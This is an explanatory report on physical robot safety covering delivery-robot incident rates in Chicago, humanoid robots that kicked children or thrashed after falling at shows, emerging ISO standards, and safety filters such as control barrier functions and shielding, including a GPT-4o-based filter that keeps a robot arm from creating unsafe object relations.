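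Kashani argues that the robots make the city safer because each trip replaces a car trip, though some may replace bicycle trips. A million miles is far too little to test this claim for the worst injuries. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles. A fleet with no deaths in a million miles could still have a true rate of up to about three per million, a couple of hundred times the American road rate. A robot at 5 mph is surely much less deadly than a car, but the evidence for that is its speed and size, not its record.

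### What counts as a serious incident

Serve counts deliveries instead of miles. CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* quotes the company's claim of "hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a single serious incident". If the total were 300,000 and each delivery had a probability *p* of a serious incident, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)^300,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000, so a record of no serious incidents is compatible with any rate up to about that level.

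If 2,000 robots, roughly Serve's whole fleet, each made five deliveries a day, a rate of one serious incident per 100,000 deliveries would mean one every ten days. Serve would need about three million deliveries without a serious incident to lower the upper limit on that rate to one in a million.

The number of deliveries is vague. Serve Robotics mentioned "tens of thousands" in the release announcing its Chicago launch, and NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI*, an undated supplier page, gives more than 100,000. All three descriptions may have been true when written, since the fleet was growing. With 100,000 deliveries, the limit would be only 1 in 33,000.

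"Serious" is harder to define. A 33-year-old man told the Chicago Tribune that he tripped over a Serve robot while running for a bus in autumn 2025 and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve's representative said he walked away with no visible marks, though the company later processed a claim for him. The table shows how the result changes if his injury counts as serious, and then if the broken shelter counts too.

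| Events counted as serious | Number in 300,000 deliveries | Best estimate | Upper limit (95%, one-sided) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serve's own count | 0 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Adding the stitches | 1 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 63,000 |
| Adding the West Town shelter | 2 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 48,000 |

The AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics delivery robot* lists a low-speed collision with a Waymo robotaxi in West Hollywood on 27 December 2024. Serve's claim does not cover this collision because the period in the claim begins five days later.

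Coco's phrase "a structure like this" is even narrower, because it excludes people, cars and the canal from which, according to city records, a Coco robot was recovered in July 2025. It would also exclude an event like the one a restaurant worker describes in ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes*, in which a robot rammed the back of her leg. Even if Hansen's sentence is accurate, a pedestrian can learn little from it about the risk of being hit.

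### Complaints and company counts

Chicago residents have reported far more incidents than the companies have. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), citing the website of a petition to pause the pilot, reports that more than 350 people had sent the petition incident reports by 8 December 2025. The companies reported only a handful of safety incidents to the city for the whole year. If a handful means five, that is one incident per 6,000 miles, compared with about one per 86 miles from the petition's count.

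The two counts probably measure different things. A petition against the robots attracts people with grievances, and nobody has to verify what they send in. Their reports can show what kinds of trouble occur, such as blocked pavements, but not how often. Company reports leave out anything that neither the robots nor the staff detected. For example, Josh Robertson, who started the petition, recalls his family instinctively getting out of a robot's way, which the robot's log might record as a clear path.

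A survey by Daniel La Spata, the alderman for the 1st Ward, drew more than 750 responses, and nearly 84% of them strongly opposed sharing the pavement with the robots, according to CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority*. He refused to let the companies expand there. Public opposition was a legitimate reason for a politician to refuse, but the survey did not measure how often the robots injure people.

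In Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, the official in charge of the city's programme calls complaints "pretty infrequent" in Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* He gives no number, so this is an informed impression. Few complaints could mean that the robots cause few problems or that residents don't know where to complain. Chicago added a category for the robots to its 311 city-services line only in December 2025, a year after Coco arrived.

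Complaints and crash counts are not enough to determine how the robots affect disabled pedestrians. These records leave out a wheelchair user who turns back because a robot is blocking the pavement, or someone who now avoids the street but doesn't file a complaint. Measuring these effects would require observers to record each encounter, the width of the pavement and who had to give way, as well as interviews with people who have changed their routes.

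A co-founder of the delivery company Robot.com told Next City that robots should stay off any pavement too narrow for them to pass a wheelchair user. This is a good rule, but he declined to give a minimum width, which route planners and city inspectors would need in order to apply the rule.

Robots can also block a pavement when each one behaves safely on its own. On 31 August 2026 a group of Coco robots clogged a Chicago pavement. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports the company's explanation that an error had made several of them reroute at once as they left their station. A protective stop on each robot does not prevent this and can make it worse, since a stationary robot is an obstacle. Prevention requires a check on the whole fleet, such as a limit on how many robots may use one stretch of pavement.

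### What operators have to report

Coco and Serve send Chicago monthly reports, which both city departments review. These reports are useful only if the city defines an incident. A rule that covered any contact with a person and any injury needing medical treatment would include the man with the stitches, whatever the company thought of his condition. The reports would also need to give each month's miles and deliveries so that anyone could calculate an incident rate.

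Other cities have focused on where robots operate, and more of them now require operators to share this data in a common format. West Hollywood's new contract adds penalties for breaking accessibility rules and for leaving the permitted area. Location data can show that a robot was on a forbidden street, but not whether it hit someone there.

Independent records depend heavily on news coverage. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026), the entry for the West Town crash, dates from July 2026, more than three months after the event, and relies on one press report. A video of that crash went viral, but minor injuries such as a bruised leg are usually neither filmed nor reported in the press, so the database can preserve known cases but cannot show how often incidents occur.

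Investigators cannot explain a crash from monthly totals. They would need the operator's commands, the video the operator was watching and the robot's own log, all timed by the same clock. Keeping that video raises privacy concerns for passers-by. CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026) reports two class actions that accuse the companies of illegally collecting biometric information. A city could require operators to save the last minute of video before any contact or emergency stop and delete most of the rest, but operators would then lose the evidence of any collision the robot failed to register.

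## Humanoid robots performing in public: when stopping is not safe

A humanoid robot that stands on two legs may fall over when its motors stop, while serving and delivery robots stay upright. Museums, parks and restaurants now have humanoids dance or perform martial arts in front of crowds. Several of the accidents reported so far involve the G1, a model from the Chinese company Unitree. Libero.it's *Il calcio improvviso e il drone che vola via* gives the G1's height as 1.32 m, about that of a nine-year-old child, and its weight as about 35 kg.

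### Why a two-legged robot has no simple safe state

A two-legged robot stands only because its software keeps measuring its tilt and correcting its joints. Cutting the power, which safety engineers call a Category 0 stop, is the usual emergency stop for a factory arm, but it makes a two-legged robot's joints go limp and the robot falls. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, an article by a maker of safety equipment, warns that a walking humanoid's fall may be worse than the danger that prompted the stop.

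Locking the joints doesn't make stopping safe. A study group at the engineering body IEEE says engineers have to assume a locked pose is unstable, since the robot may have frozen in the middle of a step (Prather and Keller, 2025, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*).

The robot can instead keep its power on and go on balancing, but it may take a quick step or swing an arm to stay up, and either can hit someone. Most safety standards require that "no new hazards shall be introduced during a stop", which is hard to guarantee with a balancing robot. If it falls with the power still on, it may kick while trying to get up.

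### How hard and how fast it falls

A falling robot releases energy equal to its mass times gravity times the drop of its centre of mass. For a 35 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.6 m, that is 35 × 9.81 × 0.6 ≈ 206 J. Larger humanoids release more. Prather and Keller put the average current model at 66 kg, and the German company Neura makes one of about 80 kg. The drops and the wheeled robot in this table are illustrations:

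| Machine | Motion | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 kg wheeled robot | Driving at 1 m/s | 20 J |
| 35 kg humanoid | Centre of mass drops 0.6 m | 206 J |
| 66 kg humanoid | Centre of mass drops 0.75 m | 486 J |
| 80 kg humanoid | Centre of mass drops 0.8 m | 628 J |

The wheeled robot would have to drive at 3.2 m/s to match the energy of the smallest humanoid's fall. Energy is only a rough guide to injury, because the floor absorbs much of it and a metal elbow does more damage than a flat, padded chest.

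A fall is also quick. If a robot of height *L* topples like a stiff, uniform rod, its head hits the floor at about √(3*gL*), or 6.2 m/s for a G1. From a tilt of 5 degrees, a G1 would take about 1.1 seconds to fall.

Prather and Keller suggest, purely as an example, a keep-out zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, reshaped to allow for the robot's own movement. This protects people who stand still, but someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 1.8 m during the fall, so they need to be at least 3.1 m away when the fall begins. A child running at 3 m/s needs to be at least 4.6 m away.

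### Two children kicked at shows

On 12 November 2025, a five-year-old girl visited the science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, with her kindergarten class. Her family says that a staff member was operating a performing robot by remote control when it suddenly moved forward and kicked her in the face. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reports the family's account that she needed three stitches and lost four teeth.

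A museum official said the operator, sent by an exhibition company, misjudged the safe distance and misoperated the robot. The official thereby admitted that the distance was wrong, but also blamed a contractor's employee. The operator's judgement seems to have been the only thing keeping the children out of reach. As in Coco's bus-shelter crash, no separate check screened a person's bad command before it reached the motors. More than nine months later, the family, the museum, the company and the kindergarten still hadn't agreed on compensation.

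In July 2026, eight months after the kick in Xiangyang, humanoid makers said they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by such a robot, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. Either they hadn't heard about the kick or they don't consider the loss of four teeth a serious injury.

The second kick, in Xinjiang in north-western China, became widely known in early June 2026. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* describes a G1 in a blue wig kicking a young boy in the stomach. The video shows the kick, and press reports say he was not seriously hurt. His mother complained that staff were slow to react.

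It is less clear who controlled this robot. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, says the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick and that such shows use moves programmed in advance. The parents say staff were operating the robot and gave them no help afterwards, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), a report by RT en Español, part of Russia's state broadcaster. Both accounts could be true, because an operator may press a button to start a fixed routine. The operator then chooses when it starts, and the program sets the path of the foot.

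Nothing in the robot's behaviour suggests that it recognised the boy as a person. Newsbeast's *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ κλώτσησε παιδί στο στομάχι* (2026) describes it staggering back, regaining its balance and continuing the show. The balance software apparently handled the collision like any other push. Ending the routine after unexpected contact would not have prevented the first kick, though it would have prevented a second.

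Lim puts the G1's kicking force at about 100 newtons and compares this to the impact of a 10 kg object, but 100 newtons is only the weight of a 10 kg object at rest. The force of a kick depends on how fast the foot is moving and how far the body gives way. If a leg with an effective mass of 3 kg hits at 4 m/s and stops over 5 cm, it delivers 24 J at an average of 480 newtons. Those inputs are guesses, but the 100-newton figure is a poor basis for calling a kick safe.

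Arms cause similar injuries. Lim mentions a G1 that hurt a child with its arm while dancing at a festival in Shanxi in March 2026. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes a G1 that turned towards the front row during a routine, hit one child in the face and grazed another. This may be the same event.

### A fallen robot that kept moving

In a video reported in February 2026, a G1 loses its balance in front of a crowd in China and thrashes its limbs as it falls to the ground. It hits a man in the nose, making it bleed. The news site Futurism says that he appeared to be the operator and had tried to catch the robot. The video doesn't show why the robot thrashed or whether anyone was sending it commands.

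Eren Chen, who shared the video, says that Unitree trains the robot to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall, and that the man may have broken his nose. Chen claims to work for Booster Robotics, which also makes humanoids, so he isn't a neutral source. Still, Futurism found other videos of fallen G1s, which often but not always thrash. NDTV describes a robot at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May 2026 that tripped and then threw kicks while performers backed away.

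Chen's explanation is plausible given how reinforcement learning works. The software practises a task many times, usually in simulation, and learns whatever earns the highest score. If the score rewards getting upright quickly and includes nothing about people nearby, a wide sweep of the leg that helps the robot up is not penalised, even if it would break someone's nose.

Cutting the power is a much better option once the robot is on the floor, because it can no longer fall. A robot at a show could go limp after every fall and stay limp until the operator confirmed that the area was clear. This would make the show duller, and the robot would need a reliable way to tell a fall from a planned dive or roll.

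The barrier that should have kept the audience back would not have protected this man, because his job put him beside the robot. Operators need a rule against catching a falling robot, and they probably need to practise following it, because it is hard to resist grabbing something that is tipping over.

### A stop control in a phone app

In March 2026, a robot danced at a hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, during a promotion for a Disney film. It knocked over tableware and scattered utensils across the diners' tables. Jacobs's *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* describes an employee holding the robot with one hand while using her phone, apparently to find the controls in its app. Two colleagues came to help and also struggled.

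Nobody was hurt. The company said that the robot was not malfunctioning and that staff had placed it closer to diners than usual. If so, distance was the main safety layer and the restaurant had removed it. Infobae, however, reported that the robot moved erratically and staff had to take it away. It is unclear from the video whether the robot was following its normal dance routine. The outcome could have been much worse than spilled sauce, because hot-pot tables hold boiling broth.

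An app is a weak stop control because someone has to have the right phone, unlock it, open the app and find the control. If that takes 15 seconds, a robot making two arm swings a second will swing its arms 30 more times. The wireless connection may also drop. A physical button can be pressed by anyone nearby. Infobae describes an accident at Tesla's factory in Texas in which an industrial robot pinned an engineer and another worker pressed the emergency stop.

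A red button on a humanoid's back would be quicker to use than an app, but pressing it would require stepping within range of the robot's arms. The button also shouldn't simply cut the power, because the robot could fall on the person pressing it or on the staff holding the robot. A handheld control that the operator must keep pressed is better. The robot sits down if the operator lets go or the signal fails.

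### What operators and barriers can do

An operator can rarely stop a kick that has already started. If the kick takes half a second and the operator takes a second to react, the kick is over before the operator responds. The operator is more useful before the move, when there is time to look at the front row and decide not to start it. In that role, the operator checks the plan, much like the remote staff who supervise delivery robots.

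Operators also shouldn't stand within the robot's reach. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* describes a robot that kicked the remote control out of its operator's hands. He had to pick it up before he could regain control. Nobody was hurt, and the developers didn't say what caused the kick. If the robot had been designed to stop when it lost the remote's signal, dropping the remote would have been enough to halt it.

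A marked-off area doesn't depend on the robot's sensors or on anyone's reactions, provided that people stay behind the line. Tape won't stop a small child, and crowds tend to edge forwards to film. A fence about 3 m from the robot would protect people from most falls and any kick made on the spot. If the routine travels across the floor, organisers would have to measure that distance from the edge of the area the robot can reach.

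A scanner along the fence could also make the robot sit down when someone crosses the line, as scanners in factories stop machines. Some humanoid makers prefer a solid barrier even among trained workers. Mint reports that robots from the American company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory.

### Standards for robots that must balance

ISO is writing the first safety standard for this kind of robot, ISO 25785-1. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to balance and could become unstable without power. The definition includes four-legged robots and two-wheeled balancing robots as well as humanoids. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* quotes Carole Franklin, head of standards at an American automation trade group, as saying that the industry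 could not easily agree on what a humanoid is.

ISO approved the project in May 2025, and the text had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved. Franklin expects publication in about May 2028. DIN lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the text as a European standard.

The standard would not have covered any of the four events. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it excludes robots whose travel a person controls entirely by remote. The original proposal, available from the British standards body BSI, was meant to fill a gap in the standards for factories. Existing standards for driverless trucks exclude balancing robots, and those for industrial robots don't cover the risks of moving around.

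Shows therefore fall back on the service-robot standard, ISO 13482. Prather and Keller point out that its guidance for makers is to minimise tipping and consult stability tests written for wheelchairs, not legged robots. An ISO technical report on robots in public areas is more relevant to shows because it covers legged robots and proposes a minimum "shy distance" from "inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected, and untrained bystanders", but it is about pavements and kerbs rather than performances.

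Reliability ratings are also a problem because they count dangerous equipment failures per hour, as they do for the serving robots' stops. A humanoid with no faulty parts can still fall if someone bumps into it or the floor is wet. Prather and Keller argue that engineers should instead measure how often a robot keeps its balance under stated conditions, much as car makers test whether a self-driving system can handle a given situation.

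No published test methods made for humanoids were found in 2025. iXBT's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) has since reported a new international standard for testing walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. Such tests may show which robots fall less often, but an organiser would also want to know where a robot lands and what its limbs do afterwards.

### Sitting down, slower limbs and wheels

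Controlled sitting uses the motors as brakes. A 35 kg robot that lowers its centre of mass by 0.6 m at 0.5 m/s takes 1.2 seconds and carries about 4 J of kinetic energy, instead of the 206 J a fall releases. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a new Agility humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling puts more of the robot on the ground, so it is less likely to topple if the power then fails.

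Neura's founder says that after a fault such as an unresponsive knee, its 80 kg robot first tries to regain its balance, and collapses onto itself if it can't. All About Industries describes a commercial product called Safe Guided Falling, meant to make a robot sink to the ground in a controlled way. These are company claims without published failure rates. All such methods also need working motors and software, which a robot may have just lost.

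Limiting limb speed near people would make kicks much weaker, but a robot sometimes needs a fast step to avoid falling. If a push sets its centre of mass moving at speed *v*, the robot must put a foot on the capture point to come to rest. This point lies *v*√(*z*/*g*) ahead, where *z* is the height of the centre of mass. For *z* = 0.7 m and *v* = 0.5 m/s, the distance is 13 cm.

While the foot is in the air, the capture point's distance from the standing foot grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every √(*z*/*g*) = 0.27 seconds. A foot starting beside the standing foot can reach it only if its average speed is at least *ev*, or 1.4 m/s. In this simple model, which ignores help from the ankles and arms, a robot with foot speed limited to 1 m/s would fall after the push.

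Limiting leg speed to 1.5 m/s would allow the recovery step and cut the energy of the 3 kg leg from 24 J at kicking speed to about 3 J. After a push twice as hard, the robot would need to step at 2.7 m/s, so it would have to sit down instead. That trade-off seems acceptable at a show, though a simpler option is to leave out the kicks when children are watching.

An overhead gantry with a tether lets staff cut the power without the robot falling, but it does not restrain the limbs. Infobae describes a laboratory robot that hung from a hook and suddenly flailed its arms towards two technicians, who disconnected it before it hurt them.

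A wide wheeled base makes the ordinary protective stop usable again, but the robot still mustn't brake too hard. If its centre of mass is 0.6 m above the floor and 0.2 m behind the front edge of the base, it begins to tip when it decelerates at 9.81 × 0.2/0.6 = 3.3 m/s², about twice the braking assumed earlier for serving robots. Wheels rule out stairs and most of the dancing, so they suit a robot that greets visitors better than one that performs martial arts.

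### Which safety questions researchers study

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviews 121 studies published since 2021, 50 of them from 2025. Physical safety is the most common topic, followed by ethical and social questions such as trust. Fewer studies cover cybersecurity or standards. The review includes only peer-reviewed work in English, so it leaves out companies' private tests.

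Cybersecurity deserves more attention for robots that people control through remotes and apps. Libero.it mentions a vulnerability called UniPwn and warns that such flaws can make a humanoid physically dangerous. An attacker who took over a performing robot could make it kick while the operator was keeping the crowd back.

Even the work on physical safety only partly addresses these accidents. One study in the review predicts a loss of balance more than a second ahead, which is almost enough time for the robot to sit down. Another gives a robot a library of "self-protective" falls that reduce damage to the robot. A fall that protects the robot's arm may still land the robot on a child, so the software would also have to direct the fall away from people.

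None of the review's four research questions covers operators or how far back an audience should stand, although too little distance was the main failure in Xiangyang and, according to the company, in Cupertino. Researchers could start by using the many videos of such shows to measure how close the front row stands and how long staff take to stop a robot.

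## A robot arm that limits its own motion

A robot arm bolted to a table has no balance to lose, so it can usually stop without hurting anyone, but the objects it carries can still do damage. For example, a collision check will allow an arm to carry a full cup of water over an open laptop because the arm doesn't hit anything. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for this problem. A language model identifies unsafe relations, such as a cup of water above a laptop, and a motion filter keeps the arm from creating them.

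The filter works the same way for spills and collisions, and it is easiest to explain with a person and a distance.

### How the filter changes a command

The designer first chooses a safety function *h*, a number calculated from the current state of the robot and its surroundings. It is positive when the state is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. Checking only whether *h* is positive would be too late, because the robot could reach the edge at full speed. The filter therefore limits how fast *h* may fall:

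d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The constant *α* is positive and has units of 1/second. The condition lets *h* fall quickly far from danger, where *h* is large, but only slowly near the edge and not at all at *h* = 0. If *h* starts at a positive value *h*₀ and the condition always holds, *h* stays at or above *h*₀e^(−*αt*), which never reaches zero.

Engineers call a function that can be used in this way a control barrier function. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives a compact definition. The definition is demanding because, in every state, at least one command within the motors' limits must satisfy the condition.

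Many times a second, the filter takes the controller's command *u*₀ and finds the closest command *u* that meets the condition:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

A harmless command passes through unchanged. When the rate of change of *h* depends linearly on the command, as it does for an arm controlled by joint speeds, finding the safe command closest to the original is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve within one control cycle. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind and combined the safety condition with a second one that steers the machine towards its goal.

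### A person walks towards the robot

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person. Let *h* be the distance minus 0.5 m, and let *α* be 0.8 per second. If the person stands still, *h* falls at the robot's approach speed, which can therefore be at most *αh*, or 0.8 × (distance − 0.5). At 1.5 m the robot may approach at up to 0.8 m/s, and at 0.75 m at up to 0.2 m/s.

When a person walks towards the robot at speed *w*, the limit falls by *w*, to 0.8 × (distance − 0.5) − *w*. For someone 1.5 m away walking at 1 m/s, the limit is −0.2 m/s, so the robot must retreat at 0.2 m/s or faster.

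| Distance | *h* | Person standing still | Person approaching at 1 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | Approach at up to 0.8 m/s | Retreat at 0.2 m/s or more |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | Approach at up to 0.4 m/s | Retreat at 0.6 m/s or more |
| 0.75 m | 0.25 m | Approach at up to 0.2 m/s | Retreat at 0.8 m/s or more |
| 0.5 m | 0 | Do not approach | Retreat at 1.0 m/s or more |

A robot that starts 1.5 m from a standing person and approaches as fast as the filter allows is 0.70 m away after two seconds and 0.52 m away after five, and it never reaches 0.5 m. This calculation gives a speed limit for every distance, so the robot can keep working near people, unlike the calculation for serving robots, which gave the separation needed for a full stop.

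The filter also leaves the harmless parts of a command unchanged. If the robot is 0.75 m from a standing person and the command is 0.6 m/s forwards and 0.3 m/s sideways, the permitted command closest to this one is 0.2 m/s forwards and 0.3 m/s sideways.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee applies to the *h* that the filter calculates, and the accuracy of that value depends on the sensors. If a camera overestimates the distance by 10 cm, the robot can come within 40 cm of the person. If a measurement is 0.2 seconds old, someone walking at 1 m/s has moved 20 cm since it was taken.

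The filter also needs the person's speed, or a safe upper limit on it. Suppose it treats the walking person as standing still, and the robot heads towards them from 1.5 m as fast as the filter allows. The gap shrinks to 0.5 m in about 0.7 seconds. The filter then makes the robot back away, but too slowly, and the two collide after about 1.4 seconds.

The motors must be able to carry out the filter's commands. A robot that follows the speed limit down from a distance of 1.5 m must brake at *α*²*h*, which is 0.64 m/s² at the start. Doubling *α* would let the robot approach at 1.6 m/s from the same distance, but would require braking at 2.56 m/s².

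Retreating is harder because the robot's speed is limited. If it can back away at no more than 0.5 m/s, no command satisfies both the safety condition and the speed limit once a person walking toward it at 1 m/s is closer than 1.125 m. From there the gap closes at 0.5 m/s even if the robot retreats at full speed, and the person crosses the 0.5 m line 1.25 seconds later. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict between safety conditions and motor limits. For machines with linear equations of motion, it presents a method for calculating in advance a region in which the filter always has a solution.

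When several people are near the robot, there may be no safe command, even with strong motors. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) notes that each obstacle adds a condition and that one command has to satisfy all of them. For example, if one person walks towards the robot from 1.5 m in front while another stands 0.6 m directly behind it, the robot must back up at 0.2 m/s to avoid the first person but may back up at only 0.08 m/s because of the second.

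The guarantee doesn't ensure that the arm will finish its task, even when every assumption holds. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses resting points and endless loops that appear only when a filter is added to a controller. An arm reaching for a pen directly behind a laptop might stop in front of the laptop and stay there.

### From camera images to forbidden zones

Brunke and colleagues use the same mathematics with household objects and a seven-joint arm, the Franka FR3. The system starts with 50 to 200 images of the scene from a camera that records colour and depth. Software separates the objects in each image, works out where their surfaces lie in three dimensions and merges the views. It then labels each object with the best match from a fixed list of indoor categories. A laptop, for example, becomes a cloud of points labelled "laptop". An object that isn't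 on the list still gets the closest label, which may be wrong.

The language model GPT-4o then receives a short description of the scene, the name of the object in the gripper and the name of one object on the map. It selects the unsafe spatial relations between the two objects from a list of 12, which includes "above", "under" and "around". It also classifies whether the arm should be cautious near the mapped object and whether the gripper may rotate freely. For a cup of water and a laptop, it returns "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation". The software repeats the query about spatial relations several times and uses the majority answer. The held object's name has to include its contents, because an empty cup can safely pass over a laptop.

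The next step turns "above the laptop" into a safety function. The software copies the laptop's points to a height beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth closed shape around both sets, which gives a column over the laptop. A formula *g* equals 1 on the surface of this shape, less than 1 inside it and more than 1 outside, so *h* = *g* − 1 is positive wherever the gripper may go. The simplest shape of this family is an ellipsoid with half-widths *a*, *b* and *c*, measured from its centre:

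*h* = (*x*/*a*)² + (*y*/*b*)² + (*z*/*c*)² − 1

Two further parameters make the shape boxier, and the software fits separate shapes to the laptop's keyboard and screen.

"Caution" means a lower limit on how fast *h* may fall. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues reduced the limit from *h*² to a quarter of *h*². If the ellipsoid has a half-width of 20 cm and the gripper is level with its centre and 30 cm from it, *h* is 1.25, and the gripper may approach at up to about 10 cm/s normally and 2.6 cm/s with caution.

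Brunke and colleagues enforce the rule against tilting the cup with a penalty for rotation instead of a strict limit, because a strict limit would more often leave the filter without a solution. The filter can therefore still tilt the cup if the other conditions require it. Strict conditions also cover collisions with the surroundings, collisions of the arm with itself, and joint limits. The filter solves the whole problem 45 times a second.

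### What the arm did in the tests

Brunke and colleagues first tested GPT-4o on more than 50 constraints they had written as the correct answers. When the model had to list all the constraints for a scene at once, it found 78% of them, but only 29% of those it listed were correct. Asking about one pair at a time raised these figures to 99% and 60%.

The model therefore missed very few constraints, but it added two unnecessary ones for every three correct ones. On a crowded table, unnecessary zones could force the arm to take long detours or leave it no route. The figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on the same kind of data.

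In the main experiment, a person steered the arm by remote control while it held various objects. There were 40 trajectories for each type of filter, five for each of eight combinations of scene and object. The table shows the share of time the arm broke at least one constraint in six of these combinations.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collision filter only | Full filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
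| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The collision filter is enough for a dry sponge but does almost nothing to keep a candle away from balloons. The full filter had no violations in 40 trajectories. If the trajectories were independent, that result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 7%.

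More importantly, the zeros count violations of constraints that the system generated itself. They show that the filter enforces those constraints, but not that the constraints are the right ones. If GPT-4o had not listed candles as a hazard to balloons, the arm could have popped a balloon and still scored zero. Feng and colleagues suggest judging how controllable a robot is partly by how often it satisfies its barrier conditions, which has the same problem.

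The high percentages without a filter suggest that the operators steered through the forbidden zones on purpose. A user study of carrying a bottle gives a more typical figure, with people breaking a constraint 5% of the time and completing 120 transports an hour without the filter. With the filter, they broke none and completed 132, so it did not slow them down.

The rotation penalty cut the gripper's median turning speed by 75%, which makes a spill less likely but still possible. In a kitchen, the filter also corrected learned motion programs in five tasks. It kept a metal cup out of a microwave and a pressurised spray can off a stove.

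Nothing in these scenes moved unless the arm moved it, and the researchers assumed they knew the shape of the held object. If the arm were carrying hot tea near a child, the same steps could produce a forbidden zone around the child, but the zone would stay where the child had been when the cameras mapped the room.

### Keeping up with a changing scene

A vision-language model is too slow to redraw the zones at every control cycle. In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Chen and Chandra (2026) therefore run the model alongside the filter on a wheeled robot. The filter acts every 0.0167 seconds, while a response from the model takes 0.158 seconds on average, more than nine control cycles. A person walking at 1 m/s moves 16 cm in that time. The model only adjusts how cautious the filter is, so collision avoidance continues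 while the robot waits for a response.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) replaces the separate model with the vision-language-action model that already runs the robot. Certain parts of that model, called attention heads, reliably indicate which object the arm is about to reach for. The filter reads them at every step and treats everything else in the scene as an obstacle. In tests with moving objects, it did 43% better on average than a filter that received the correct target at the start but never updated it.

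This approach is fast, but it loses much of what Brunke and colleagues added. The filter prevents collisions, but it would not stop the arm from carrying water over a laptop. It also depends on the model it is supposed to check. If the model mistakenly selects a child's hand as the target, the filter stops treating the hand as an obstacle.

Other successors keep the reasoning about objects and improve how they pass it to the filter. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) has a vision-language model write rules with the words "on", "near", "around" and "between". For "around", the software widens an object's outline in the image, and for "between" it fills in the space between two objects. It then projects these areas onto a grid and counts how often each cell appears safe or unsafe. A cell with 12 safe observations and 3 unsafe ones gets an 80% chance of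 being safe. A cell seen only once, as safe, gets 100%, so the system should probably also require a minimum number of observations.

Some tasks, such as putting a spray can on a hot stove, are unsafe whatever route the arm takes. A filter that can only alter movements would presumably leave the arm holding the can near the stove. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) let the vision-language model reject a task before the arm moves if the task could end in irreversible damage. Otherwise, the model names dangerous pairs of objects, and the system keeps the arm out of the space where they would endanger each other.

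### Shielding: a table of permitted actions

A simulated agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions to find out which are bad. Shielding stops it from taking the dangerous ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a table of the permitted actions for each situation. The agent can choose from this table, or it can choose freely and have the shield replace any forbidden action.

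One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and it must stay open for at least three seconds. If nobody draws water, up to 6 litres can enter before the valve can close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. From 93 litres the level can rise to 99, which is allowed, but from 94 it could reach 100, which is not.

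The software builds the table by treating safety as a game between the agent and the environment. It first marks every state that breaks a rule. It then marks every state from which the environment could force a violation whatever the agent did, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent out of the marked states. For the tank, the game has 602 states and the computation takes less than a second.

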